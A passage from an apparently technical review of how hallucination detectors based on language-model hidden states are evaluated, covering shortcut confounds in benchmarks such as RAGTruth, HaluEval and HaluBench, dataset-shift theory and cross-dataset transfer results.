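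The task rule is useless within a single task because it gives every answer the same score. ReDeEP also does much worse within single tasks than on the whole set. The table shows ReDeEP's AUROC, with the share of hallucinated answers in brackets, and the last column shows the task rule's AUROC. For Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, the values in the last column are calculated from the hallucination counts implied by the published precision and recall.

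| Model | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries | All tasks | Task rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.40 (82%) | 0.64 (35%) | 0.58 (34%) | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 (92%) | 0.65 (24%) | 0.53 (22%) | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.51 (88%) | 0.60 (52%) | 0.56 (21%) | 0.75 | 0.73 |

For all three models, the score is higher on the whole set than on any single task, and the task rule comes within about 0.02 of the whole-set score. ReDeEP looks best on Llama-2-13B, where the tasks differ most in how often the model hallucinates. The 0.40 for Llama-2-7B's descriptions isn't clearly worse than chance, since only 27 of those answers are sound.

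### How mixing tasks raises AUROC

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks with 100 answers each, and 90 of the answers in task A and 30 in task B are hallucinated. A detector recognizes only the task and gives every answer in A a higher score than every answer in B. Pairing each of the 120 hallucinated answers with each of the 80 sound ones gives 9,600 pairs.

| Hallucinated answer from | Sound answer from | Pairs | Credit |
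|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | 6,300 |
| A | A | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 (ties) |
| B | B | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | 1,050 (ties) |
| B | A | 30 × 10 = 300 | 0 |

The total credit is 7,800 out of 9,600, an AUROC of 0.81, although the detector is at chance within each task.

Suppose a second detector doesn't use the task and ranks a hallucinated answer above a sound one 70% of the time, whichever tasks the two answers come from. Its AUROC is 0.70, both overall and within each task. It scores lower on the mixed benchmark than the detector that uses only the task, but only the second detector could help someone decide which summaries to check.

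Task type does help predict errors. If a model gets most business descriptions wrong, its business descriptions deserve more suspicion. But the operator usually knows which task the system is performing and can look up that task's error rate without a detector, so a detector is useful for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers within a task.

This shortcut is easy to learn from hidden states. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic probe on Llama-2-7B's last-layer hidden state at the last token to recognize data-to-text prompts, which contain data in the distinctive JSON format. The probe separated them perfectly from the other prompts (AUROC 1.0). A probe trained on all of RAGTruth can therefore always identify the task, and doing so helps it predict the labels.

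Hidden states still seem to carry some evidence of unsupported content after controlling for the task, but much less than scores across all tasks suggest. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained logistic probes to detect hallucinations, which scored 0.80 on all tasks together and 0.64 to 0.69 within single tasks. The within-task scores may be partly due to choosing the best layer separately for each task. With the layer that did best on the whole dataset, the probes scored only 0.56 to 0.60 when trained and tested on one task. The team's version of SAPLMA scored 0.75 overall and 0.55 to 0.60 within tasks.

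### Answers written in advance

Many benchmarks use supplied answers. For *HaluEval* (2023), a widely used collection, ChatGPT was instructed to write hallucinated answers, and a filtering step selected the difficult ones. In the question-answering part, the correct answers are the reference answers from HotpotQA, which are usually only a few words long.

If a benchmark's hallucinated and correct answers have different authors, a probe may learn to recognize the author's style. If the model under test wrote neither answer, its hidden states may reflect how familiar or surprising the text is, which may not resemble what happens inside the model when it makes its own mistakes.

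*PARALLAX* is the largest attempt in this literature to measure the effect of supplied answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B with six test sets. They class four of these as using supplied answers: HaluEval, TruthfulQA, MedHallu (medical questions) and a set of legal questions. They class the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as live, meaning the model answers freely and its answers are labelled afterwards. On the study's other eleven models, they ran only four methods and two test sets. In total, they ran 218 of the 1,584 possible combinations of method, test set and model.

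The study's main control is a text-only score that compares the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers without using hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal set, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu reason that a detector no better than this control may only be picking up differences in wording. They flag any result within 0.05 of the control as a likely artefact.

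A more direct test on HaluEval compared supplied answers with answers that the model generated live. The PARALLAX probe's AUROC was 0.96 on the supplied answers and 0.62 on the live ones, so its advantage over chance shrank from 0.46 to 0.12, or by about three quarters.

This fall is consistent with the probe having learned to tell reference answers from ChatGPT's inventions. But the paper does not state how many live answers the test used or who labelled them. If there were 100, half of them hallucinated, the 95% confidence interval around 0.62 would run from about 0.51 to 0.73. The kind of hallucination also changed along with the author. A model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than errors another model made on request, even for a detector that uses no shortcut.

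Supplied answers did not help every method. Only six of the 22 scored above 0.85 on HaluEval. The study's version of SAPLMA scored 0.54, although it was trained on the same labels as the PARALLAX probe. SAPLMA uses the hidden state of the last token, whereas the PARALLAX probe averages hidden states over the whole answer, and averaging may make differences in wording easier to detect.

### Weaknesses in the PARALLAX results

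Some of the study's figures contradict one another. The table lists five cases that affect its conclusions.

| Result | Value in one place | Value elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Text control on HaluBench | about 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Range of all methods on RAGTruth | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| PARALLAX probe on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 and 0.64 |
| PARALLAX probe on MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Perturbation method on HaluEval | 0.54 | 0.97 |

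The HaluEval values matter most for the argument about supplied answers. The 0.64 comes from an experiment on transfer between datasets, in which Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained and tested the probe on HaluEval alone. They do not explain why this value is so far below 0.96. If 0.64 were the correct baseline, live generation would have made almost no difference.

The text control has a problem of its own. As printed, its formula is

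s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref)),

where r_hal is the hallucinated answer and r_ref the reference answer. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts in which rare words weigh more, and cos is the cosine similarity of the two lists. Nothing in the formula depends on which of the two answers the control is supposed to score, so both get the same value. On a test set made of such pairs, every value occurs once among the hallucinated answers and once among the sound ones. The AUROC must then be exactly 0.5, so the formula cannot have produced 0.98.

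The actual program presumably computes something else, perhaps the similarity between the answer being scored and the reference. A correct answer would then be compared with itself and get the maximum similarity of 1, so a near-perfect AUROC would be unsurprising. It would show that a program with the answer key can recognize the right answer, but it would be little evidence about the shortcuts available to a detector without the key.

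Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that the model has the answer key because the prompts contain both the correct and the hallucinated answer. Others use HaluEval differently. In *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a set of safety and security tests for language models, each HaluEval prompt contains either factual or hallucinated content. If the prompts in *PARALLAX* contained both answers, the effect may be specific to those prompts.

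RAGTruth may be difficult, but the results on it also don't establish an upper limit on how well detectors can perform. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that no method does significantly better than chance there. Yet in their main table, a method based on how much hidden states vary between sampled answers has an AUROC of 0.78, and another method, PRISM, has 0.39. Their probes scored about 0.47, whereas the logistic probes of Dubanowska and colleagues scored well above chance on the same dataset, though with a different model and more training data.

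Methods that compare several sampled answers may have been at a disadvantage throughout this study. The methods section mentions ten random samples per prompt, but according to an appendix, all generation used a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most probable token. The ten samples would then be essentially identical, so these methods would have no disagreement to detect. Low scores for SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy in this study are therefore poor evidence against those methods.

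### Where HaluBench's answers come from

On HaluBench, one of the two test sets that the study classes as live, the PARALLAX probe reached 0.915 and SAPLMA 0.911. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat these as results on freely generated answers, labelled afterwards by an automatic judge. HaluBench's makers describe something different. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, assembled about 15,000 answers from six existing datasets:

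| Source | Answers | Origin of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 10,000 | reference answers, and hallucinations written by ChatGPT |
| FinanceBench, DROP, COVID-QA, PubMedQA | about 4,000 | reference answers, half of them altered by GPT-4o |
| RAGTruth | 900 | answers written by several language models |

Two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu exclude from their conclusions because of its artefacts. Only the RAGTruth part, 6% of the total, consists of answers that models gave in ordinary use of the prompts. Llama-3.3-70B, the model under test, is not one of the six models that generated RAGTruth's answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't describe generating and labelling new answers. If they didn't, the model under test generated none of the answers in HaluBench or RAGTruth, and all six test sets in the study use supplied answers.

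Other results in *PARALLAX* fit this reading. The text control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, higher than on two of the sets classed as using supplied answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the method with the highest HaluBench score, 0.97, as requiring supplied answers. A probe trained on HaluEval did better on HaluBench than on any other test set.

For the four HaluBench sources in the middle row, GPT-4o changed the correct answer as little as possible while making it inconsistent with the source text, so a probe has fewer differences in length and style to exploit than in HaluEval. Experts who checked 200 of these answers agreed with 94% of the labels. Ravi and colleagues report results for each source separately, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu report only one figure for the mixture, 0.915. Readers therefore can't tell whether that figure holds for the minimally altered answers or comes mainly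 from HaluEval.

Despite these problems, the study shows that simple supervised probes on upper layers agree well with HaluBench's labels and clearly outperform the methods trained without labels on that benchmark. It remains plausible that supplied answers can inflate a detector's score, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The study does not show that any probe reaches 0.91 on answers written by the model it monitors.

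### A direction learned from paired answers

Better evidence that results on supplied answers may not carry over comes from a study that set out to analyse them. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of paired examples, in which factual and hallucinated answers are both supplied. They averaged the hidden states of the hallucinated answers, averaged those of the factual answers, and subtracted one from the other:

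δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The result, δ, is a direction in the space of hidden states. The position of each answer's hidden state along δ is a single number, which had a mean AUROC of 0.83 when used alone as a detector. A regularized logistic probe using the full hidden state reached 0.95. When Lee and colleagues removed δ from the hidden states, detection fell to chance.

They then tried the direction on generated answers in a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 817 TruthfulQA examples (447 factual and 370 hallucinated). On paired answers, the full probe had an AUROC of 0.943. On generated answers, the direction learned from the pairs had an AUROC of 0.477, which is indistinguishable from chance at this sample size.

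Comparing these two figures overstates the loss, because one comes from a probe that uses the whole hidden state and the other from a single direction. On paired TruthfulQA answers, the single direction had an AUROC of 0.815 with the base version of the same model. The fairer comparison is from about 0.82 to 0.48, which is still a fall from moderately good detection to no better than chance.

The direction separating hallucinated from factual answers also differed between the two settings. The cosine similarity between the direction for paired answers and the one for generated answers was −0.095, so they were almost at right angles. Lee and colleagues did not report how well a probe trained on generated answers would have done, but other researchers, including Mrykhin and Malykh, have trained such probes with some success. The pilot shows that, in this case, a detector fitted to supplied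 answers had learned something other than how to recognize the model's own errors. It doesn't rule out that hidden states carry information about those errors.

Lee and colleagues argue that the mean shift is not an artefact. Answer length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.61 on their datasets, and correcting for length changed the probe's score by no more than 0.003. The shift appeared in all three models. Performance was at chance with random labels, and also after the direction was removed. Pushing Qwen's hidden states along the direction made its choices on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA less truthful, while removing the direction made them more truthful.

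The length test is convincing, but it covers only length. Three models given the same texts would all pick up the same difference in style, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right. The effect of removing δ doesn't show this either, because once the two groups have the same average, a linear probe has little left to use, whatever had separated them. The intervention is better evidence, since it shows that the direction influences which answers the model prefers. But Lee and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark, where the model again chooses between supplied answers, and they acknowledge that only tests on freely generated text could rule out confounds of this kind.

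### Negated sentences

A probe can also rely on the form of a sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examined SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell had tested by holding out one topic at a time. That procedure guards against the probe learning a topic's vocabulary. But nearly all the sentences were plain affirmative statements, so the test could not show how the probe would handle other kinds of sentence.

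Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the detector for LLaMA-30b, a larger model, and confirmed that it worked on held-out topics. They then negated some test sentences, so "The earth orbits the sun" (true) became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" (false). About half the negated sentences were true. The next table gives the range of accuracy across the three layers they tried.

| Test sentences | Scientific facts | Companies |
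|---|---|---|
| Original | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after training on more data | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The measured accuracy of 37–41% on negated sentences lies between what two hypothetical probes would achieve. Because negation reverses the correct verdict, a probe that ignored the word "not" and was right on 82% of the original facts would be right on only 18% of the negated ones. A probe that treated every negated sentence as false would get about 50%. The real probes seem to have responded partly to whether the words in a sentence belong together, such as "earth", "orbit" and "sun", and only partly to what the sentence asserts.

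More training data helped only a little. For the last row, Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probes on all the original sentences, including the affirmative versions of the test sentences, and on negated sentences from the other topic. A probe that had learned a general representation of truth should have classified the test sentences easily. They conclude that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones.

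This finding applies to particular probes, not to everything hidden states contain. *Truth is Universal*, a later paper on this failure, describes a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Better training can apparently overcome the problem with negation, but Azaria and Mitchell's original test did not reveal it.

Negation matters in practice because real answers contain it. A medical assistant may tell one user that a drug interacts with alcohol and another that it does not. A detector that mainly responds to whether "drug", "interacts" and "alcohol" are associated would give both answers similar scores.

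### Controls

Each of these explanations predicts a different result when an evaluator changes the test, so a few additional measurements can tell them apart.

| Control | What the evaluator does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Naive baselines | Scores answers by task, length or wording alone | Whether a trivial rule does as well as the detector |
| Scores per task | Computes AUROC separately for each task and data source | Reliance on task type |
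| Live answers | Has the monitored model write the answers, then labels them | Reliance on who wrote the answer |
| Changed wording | Negates or rephrases statements and updates the labels | Reliance on sentence form |
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the labels at random and repeats the measurement | Chance results and errors in the procedure |

Naive baselines take almost no effort to run, and on RAGTruth one such rule changed the interpretation of several published results. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend them for all new detectors, along with comparisons against simple linear probes and tests of logical consistency such as negation. They also suggest testing whether a detector can mark which part of an answer is wrong, which a detector that has only recognized the task could not do. RAGTruth allows this test because its annotators marked the unsupported words, but Dubanowska and colleagues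 knew of no detector based purely on hidden states that had been evaluated this way.

A detector that relies entirely on a shortcut will still pass a shuffled-label test, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every feature, including shortcuts. Hussain and Kantarcioglu randomly reassigned the test labels 30 times and found that the average AUROC was close to 0.5, as expected. They attribute one method's perfect AUROC of 1.00 on HaluEval to an artefact, yet that method's average with shuffled labels was also 0.500.

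Lee and colleagues also report chance performance with random labels. If an evaluator shuffles the labels before training, a score above 0.5 can indicate that information about the test answers has leaked into training. This check doesn't detect shortcuts either.

The control is more useful if the evaluator shuffles labels only among answers to the same task, so that each task keeps its share of hallucinated answers. In the example with tasks A and B, the detector that uses only the task would still have an AUROC of 0.81 after shuffling, the same as with the real labels, which shows that it provides no information beyond the task. A detector that also distinguishes hallucinated answers from others within each task would score higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. Evaluators can also shuffle labels within groups defined by other known features, such as bands of answer length.

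Live answers remove the problem of authorship, but a probe may instead learn to recognize difficult questions, because models make more mistakes on some questions than on others. The semantic entropy probe can even give a score before the model has written anything. Such an early score may be a useful warning, but it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Paired examples avoid this problem because each question comes with both kinds of answer. An evaluator can get the benefits of both designs by having the model answer each question several times and comparing its hallucinated and sound answers to the same question.

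Mrykhin and Malykh's trivia test meets some of these conditions. All its questions are of one type, and the models generated the answers themselves, so neither task type nor a difference in authorship can explain the AUROC of 0.762. Question difficulty could still explain part of it, and so could answer length, since a longer answer is more likely to contain the reference.

Passing all the controls shows that, for one model and one kind of task, a detector ranks hallucinated answers above sound ones more reliably than any shortcut the evaluator tested. This is much stronger evidence than a high AUROC alone, but it doesn't prove that the detector responds to fabrication itself, because the detector may rely on a shortcut that nobody tested. Such a shortcut does no harm while it remains correlated with hallucination, but the detector can fail without warning when users ask different questions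 or the operator changes the prompt.

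## How deployment differs from the test set, and what can be inferred across the gap

Passing every control on a benchmark shows only that a detector works on that benchmark's answers. In deployment, the questions and documents are different, and the answers often come from a newer version of the model. Any such difference between test data and deployment data is a distribution shift, and its effect on the detector depends on what has changed.

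### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the detector's input, such as a hidden state, and let y be the correct label, 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a sound one. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination, and it factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y given x) · p(x) = p(x given y) · p(y).

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2011) defines dataset shift as any change in p(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and distinguishes three main cases. Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y) is the base rate, the share of answers that are hallucinated.

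| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y given x) | Users upload longer documents or ask about new topics |
| Prior probability shift, or label shift | p(y) | p(x given y) | A better model errs less often, but its errors still produce the same kinds of hidden state |
| Concept shift | p(y given x) | p(x) | After a model update, a pattern of activations that used to accompany invented answers accompanies correct ones |

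A pure label shift changes the share of alarms that are correct but leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random hallucinated answer above a random sound one, however common each is. Covariate shift can raise or lower AUROC. For instance, it can lower AUROC by increasing the share of answers that the detector ranks poorly. Concept shift can push AUROC below 0.5.

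Concept shift occurs even with the same model when the operator and the benchmark define hallucination differently, or when facts change after the model's training.

Real changes usually combine more than one kind of shift. A better model, for example, errs less often and also computes different hidden states. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such combined shifts rare and, at the time, impossible to correct for. They are probably the norm for language models, because developers replace the models often.

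### Changes to the model itself

A detector that uses only text gets the same input whenever the question and answer are the same. A probe's input also depends on the model's weights and on everything in the prompt, so it can change even if the answer stays the same word for word.

- **A new system prompt.** These are the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's question. Attention heads carry information from them into the hidden states of all later tokens.
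- **Quantisation.** The operator stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, to save memory. The rounding slightly alters every hidden state.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training changes the weights themselves.
- **A replaced model.** The hidden states may have a different length, so that the old probe can't run at all. If the lengths happen to match, the 500th number in one model still has no fixed relation to the 500th in an unrelated one.

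The best layers for detecting hallucinations differ between models. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes on three 4-bit models worked best at layers 13–18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral, but at layers 19–25 of 28 for Qwen.

A probe can still work after the hidden states change, because its score, w·h + b, depends only on the part of the hidden state h that lies along w. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this with probes for harmful requests, a different task from hallucination detection. He trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on a stronger model's output. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes'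 AUROC on held-out types of prompt changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

Simple geometry makes this less surprising. If the two classes form equally wide, round, bell-shaped clouds and the only change is that the direction separating them rotates by an angle θ, a probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. At 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. At 90° the AUROC would fall to 0.5, which is chance. The direction that Lee and colleagues learned from paired answers was almost at right angles to the one for generated answers, and it performed at chance.

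The harmful-request result gives only limited reassurance about hallucination, because whether an answer is hallucinated depends partly on what the model knows, which an update can change. The harmfulness of a request depends on the request itself, and the base model and its successors received the same requests. Tsatsos also gave every model raw prompts, without the chat format or a system prompt, so he did not test the effect of changing either.

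Updating a model can also change the performance of detectors outside the white-box group. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on question answering and counted wrong answers as hallucinations. For LLaMA-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of a detector based on the probability the model gave its own answer rose from 0.815 to between 0.866 and 0.888. The models' accuracy rose by only a few percentage points. Linear probes on hidden states, refitted after fine-tuning, gave mixed results, so retraining a probe after an update doesn't guarantee that it will regain its old AUROC.

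### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, an evaluator can correct a benchmark result without labelling any new answers. The method, importance weighting, gives each benchmark answer the weight

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_bench(x),

which is how much more common its kind of input is in use than on the benchmark. The average of the weighted errors then estimates the error rate in use.

Suppose a benchmark has 800 answers about short documents and 200 about long ones, and the detector misclassifies 10% of the first group and 30% of the second. In deployment, 30% of the answers are about short documents and 70% are about long ones.

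| Documents | Benchmark answers | Errors | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 800 | 80 | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 | 30 |
| Long | 200 | 60 | 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 | 210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | | 240 |

The error rate is 14% on the benchmark, but the weighted estimate for deployment is 24%. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved that weighting errors in this way gives an almost unbiased estimate under covariate shift, whatever the classifier. The estimate is less precise, though, because most of the total weight falls on the 200 long-document answers. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the 1,000 answers give only about as much precision as 390 unweighted ones.

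The weighted estimate depends on two conditions. The first is overlap, which means that every kind of input that occurs in use must also occur in the benchmark. If some users upload German contracts and the benchmark has none, no weight can make up for the missing answers. The second is that p(y given x) stays the same. If the model now hallucinates more often on long documents that look the same to the detector, the 30% error rate may no longer hold, and the weighted estimate would then be wrong.

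Both conditions are hard to satisfy when x is a list of 4,096 numbers, because two answers will almost never have the same hidden state. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows how little an unchanged p(y given x) guarantees when inputs don't repeat. In one example, the benchmark inputs are evenly spaced points on a line, all labelled 0, and the inputs in use are the points halfway between them, all correctly labelled 1. No input has two labels, so p(y given x) is formally unchanged, and the two sets of points are distributed almost identically. Yet a rule that is perfect on the benchmark is wrong about nearly every input in use. In practice, evaluators have to group answers by a few features, such as document length, and assume the relation between input and label is stable within each group.

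Label shift requires different weights, p_use(y) / p_bench(y). *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two corrections can give different results for the same data. Suppose 30% of benchmark answers are hallucinated, and a detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest, or 31% of all answers. In use, it flags 17%. If the evaluator knows only whether each answer was flagged, either kind of shift could explain the drop.

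| Per 1,000 answers in use | If covariate shift | If label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 170 |
| Flagged and hallucinated | 132 | 80 |
| Hallucinated but not flagged | 72 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 65% | 80% |

The alarm rate can't show which column is correct. An evaluator has to know, or assume, what kind of change took place.

### The domain adaptation bound

Importance weighting produces an estimate under strong assumptions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, instead derived an upper limit on the error rate in a new setting, without assuming that p(y given x) stays the same. Let h be a detector with a fixed threshold, and H the set of all detectors of its type, such as all logistic probes on one layer. S stands for the source, here the benchmark, and T for the target, here the deployment. Then

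ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

| Term | Meaning | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| ε_T(h) | The detector's error rate in use | The quantity to be limited |
| ε_S(h) | Its error rate on benchmark data | Labelled benchmark answers |
| d(S, T) | Twice the largest change, between benchmark and use, in how often any two detectors in H disagree | Unlabelled answers from both settings |
| λ | The lowest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single detector in H can achieve | Labelled answers from both settings |

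To prove the bound, let h* be the detector that achieves λ. In deployment, h can err only where h* errs or where h and h* disagree. They can disagree at most ½ d(S, T) more often in deployment than on the benchmark, and on the benchmark they disagree only where at least one of them errs. Adding these amounts gives the bound.

An evaluator can approximate the divergence d by training a classifier to tell benchmark inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier can't do better than chance, the divergence is small. If it separates them perfectly, d reaches its maximum of 2, and the bound allows any error rate. This can easily happen with hidden states. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a probe to recognize data-to-text prompts, and it separated them perfectly from prompts for the other tasks in RAGTruth.

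λ measures how well a single rule can work in both settings. It includes the error rate in deployment, so nobody can estimate it without labels from deployment. Ben-David and colleagues regard a small λ as the most relevant case for domain adaptation. A small λ is a reasonable assumption in their example of a spam filter, since users mostly agree on what spam is. For a probe, it means that at least one probe of the same type works well both on the benchmark and in deployment. Whether such a probe exists is uncertain after a model update, or when the benchmark consists of supplied answers.

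The bound is also too loose to give a useful number for most probes. When an evaluator estimates d from samples, the full theorem adds a margin for sampling error, which grows with the number of parameters in the detector. For a logistic probe on Llama-2-7B, which has 4,097 parameters, reducing this margin to 0.1 at 95% confidence would require about 260 million unlabelled answers from each setting. The bound is more useful for showing which facts the inference depends on.

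### Two deployments with identical traffic

Suppose advice services in countries A and B answer tax questions using the same model, system prompt and detector. An answer counts as hallucinated if it is false under the law in force. When the model was trained, both countries had the same rules and were considering the same reform. Only country B has since adopted it. The model's training data covered the old rules at length and the reform only briefly, so the detector gives low hallucination scores to answers that state an old rule and high scores to answers that state a reformed one.

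Users in both countries ask the same 1,000 questions without naming the country, and the model gives the same answers. Of these answers, 120 are flagged and state a reformed rule, which is false in A and true in B. Another 120 are unflagged and state a rule that the reform replaces, which is true in A and false in B. The remaining answers have the same label in both countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
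|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 200 | 200 |
| of which false | 160 | 40 |
| Unflagged answers | 800 | 800 |
| of which false | 40 | 160 |
| Base rate | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 20% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% |
| Error rate | 8% | 32% |

The detector works well in A, but in B it flags 20% of the false answers and 20% of the true ones, so an alarm is no evidence that an answer is false. The questions, answers, hidden states and scores are the same in both cases, so anything an evaluator could compute from them is too, including the alarm rate and the distance from the benchmark data. Even knowing the base rate would not help an evaluator tell A from B. Tasche (2023) points out that evaluators generally cannot infer the base rate from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

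The domain adaptation bound accounts for the difference exactly. With A as the source and B as the target, the divergence is zero because the inputs are the same. The correct labels differ for 240 of the 1,000 answers, and any detector must misjudge each of these in one country or the other, so λ is at least 0.24. Adding the detector's error rate in A, 0.08, gives 0.32, its error rate in B.

The example leaves out the country, which an operator would know. Adding it to the prompt would make the hidden states differ, so the operator could see that the traffic had changed, but not whether the detector had become better or worse. An operator who has read about the reform could predict the problem, using knowledge that isn't in the traffic.

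Garg and colleagues prove the general result that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in a new setting can be determined from unlabelled data only if those data, the source data and the assumptions about the shift together determine p(y given x) there. They still propose a method for estimating accuracy without new labels. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on the source data, then takes the share of new examples above the same threshold as the estimate. Across a range of mostly image datasets, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods, so many real shifts are evidently milder than the worst case. However, the method would return the same estimate for countries A and B, and that estimate would be wrong for at least one of them.

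### The inference, premise by premise

An evaluator needs all of the following premises to conclude that a detector's error rate in use will be similar to its benchmark error rate, once the benchmark rate is reweighted for the different mix of inputs.

| Premise | Can benchmark data test it? |
|---|---|
| The labels match the operator's definition of hallucination | Yes, if people relabel a sample of answers by that definition |
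| The measured agreement is not due to chance | Yes, with enough test answers |
| The agreement does not come from a shortcut that fails in use | Partly, because controls cover only the shortcuts someone thought to test |
| The model, its numerical precision and the prompt format are the same in use | No, but the operator's records can |
| The benchmark includes every kind of input that occurs in use | No, but unlabelled traffic can |
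| Answers with the same input are equally likely to be hallucinated in both settings | No, this takes labelled answers from use |
| These conditions still hold after the test | No, this takes repeated checks |

The inference is strongest when little changes between test and use. An operator who ran the same Qwen3 model that Mrykhin and Malykh tested, with the same prompt and similar trivia questions, could reasonably expect an AUROC near their 0.762. The correct answers to most trivia questions don't change, so p(y given x) should be fairly stable. The inference is much weaker for a regularly updated model that answers questions about current law or company policy.

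Tests across several benchmarks provide indirect evidence about whether p(y given x) is stable. If a detector fails when researchers move it from one dataset to another, an operator has little reason to expect it to work on a third. Success on many different datasets makes success in deployment more plausible, but it doesn't replace labels from the deployment itself. Even a small number of these labels can be very informative. If the tax services had experts check 100 randomly chosen unflagged answers in each country, the experts would be expected to find about 5 false answers in A and about 20 in B.

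## How well detectors transfer: the experiments

Researchers test transfer by training a detector on one collection of answers and scoring it on another. Published results range from chance-level performance to nearly the same performance as on the training collection. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they analysed does better than random outside its training data. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that one probe works across four sets of questions without retraining. Both findings can be correct because the two experiments changed different things.

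A detector may score low on a new dataset because it failed to transfer or because the dataset is hard for every detector of that kind. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs to compare its score with that of a detector of the same design trained on the new dataset. Many papers instead compare it with the detector's score on the old dataset, which can exaggerate or hide the loss from transfer.

### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

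Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where the model answers a question from a short Wikipedia passage. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-2-7B. The random forest combines many decision trees, and the sparse-autoencoder classifier uses features that a separate network extracts from the hidden states.

| Detector | Trained and tested on RAGTruth | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD | Trained and tested on SQuAD |
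|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 | not given |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The linear probe's fall from 0.80 to 0.51 overstates the effect of moving to SQuAD, because the 0.80 includes the help the probe gets from recognizing RAGTruth's tasks. A probe trained on SQuAD itself reaches only 0.69, which is a fairer baseline. Even by that comparison, the transferred probe lost nearly all its ability to detect hallucinations. With Llama-3-8B, the corresponding figures are 0.70 and 0.50. ReDeEP scores 0.52 on SQuAD whichever dataset supplies its settings, so its result there reflects a weak detector and can't be used to judge transfer.

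In this test, the language model and the probe's design stayed the same, but the questions, passages and labelling method changed. People annotated RAGTruth for content that the source does not support, whereas Llama-3-70B labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. A difference between tasks can't fully explain the result, because a probe trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering task also scored 0.51.

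The linear probe's figures are also uncertain. In most rows, its AUROC equals its reported recall to two decimals, which happens when a program computes AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores and averages recall over both classes. A probe could then rank SQuAD answers fairly well and still appear to be at chance, if nearly all its scores fell on the same side of the threshold. Its F1 on SQuAD was between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the training task, which suggests that it gave nearly every answer the same verdict.

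SAPLMA's figures don't seem to have this problem. The detector flagged nearly every SQuAD answer, so an AUROC computed from its verdicts would be close to 0.50, but the published value is 0.55. The fall from 0.75 to 0.55 is therefore better evidence that the ranking itself got worse.

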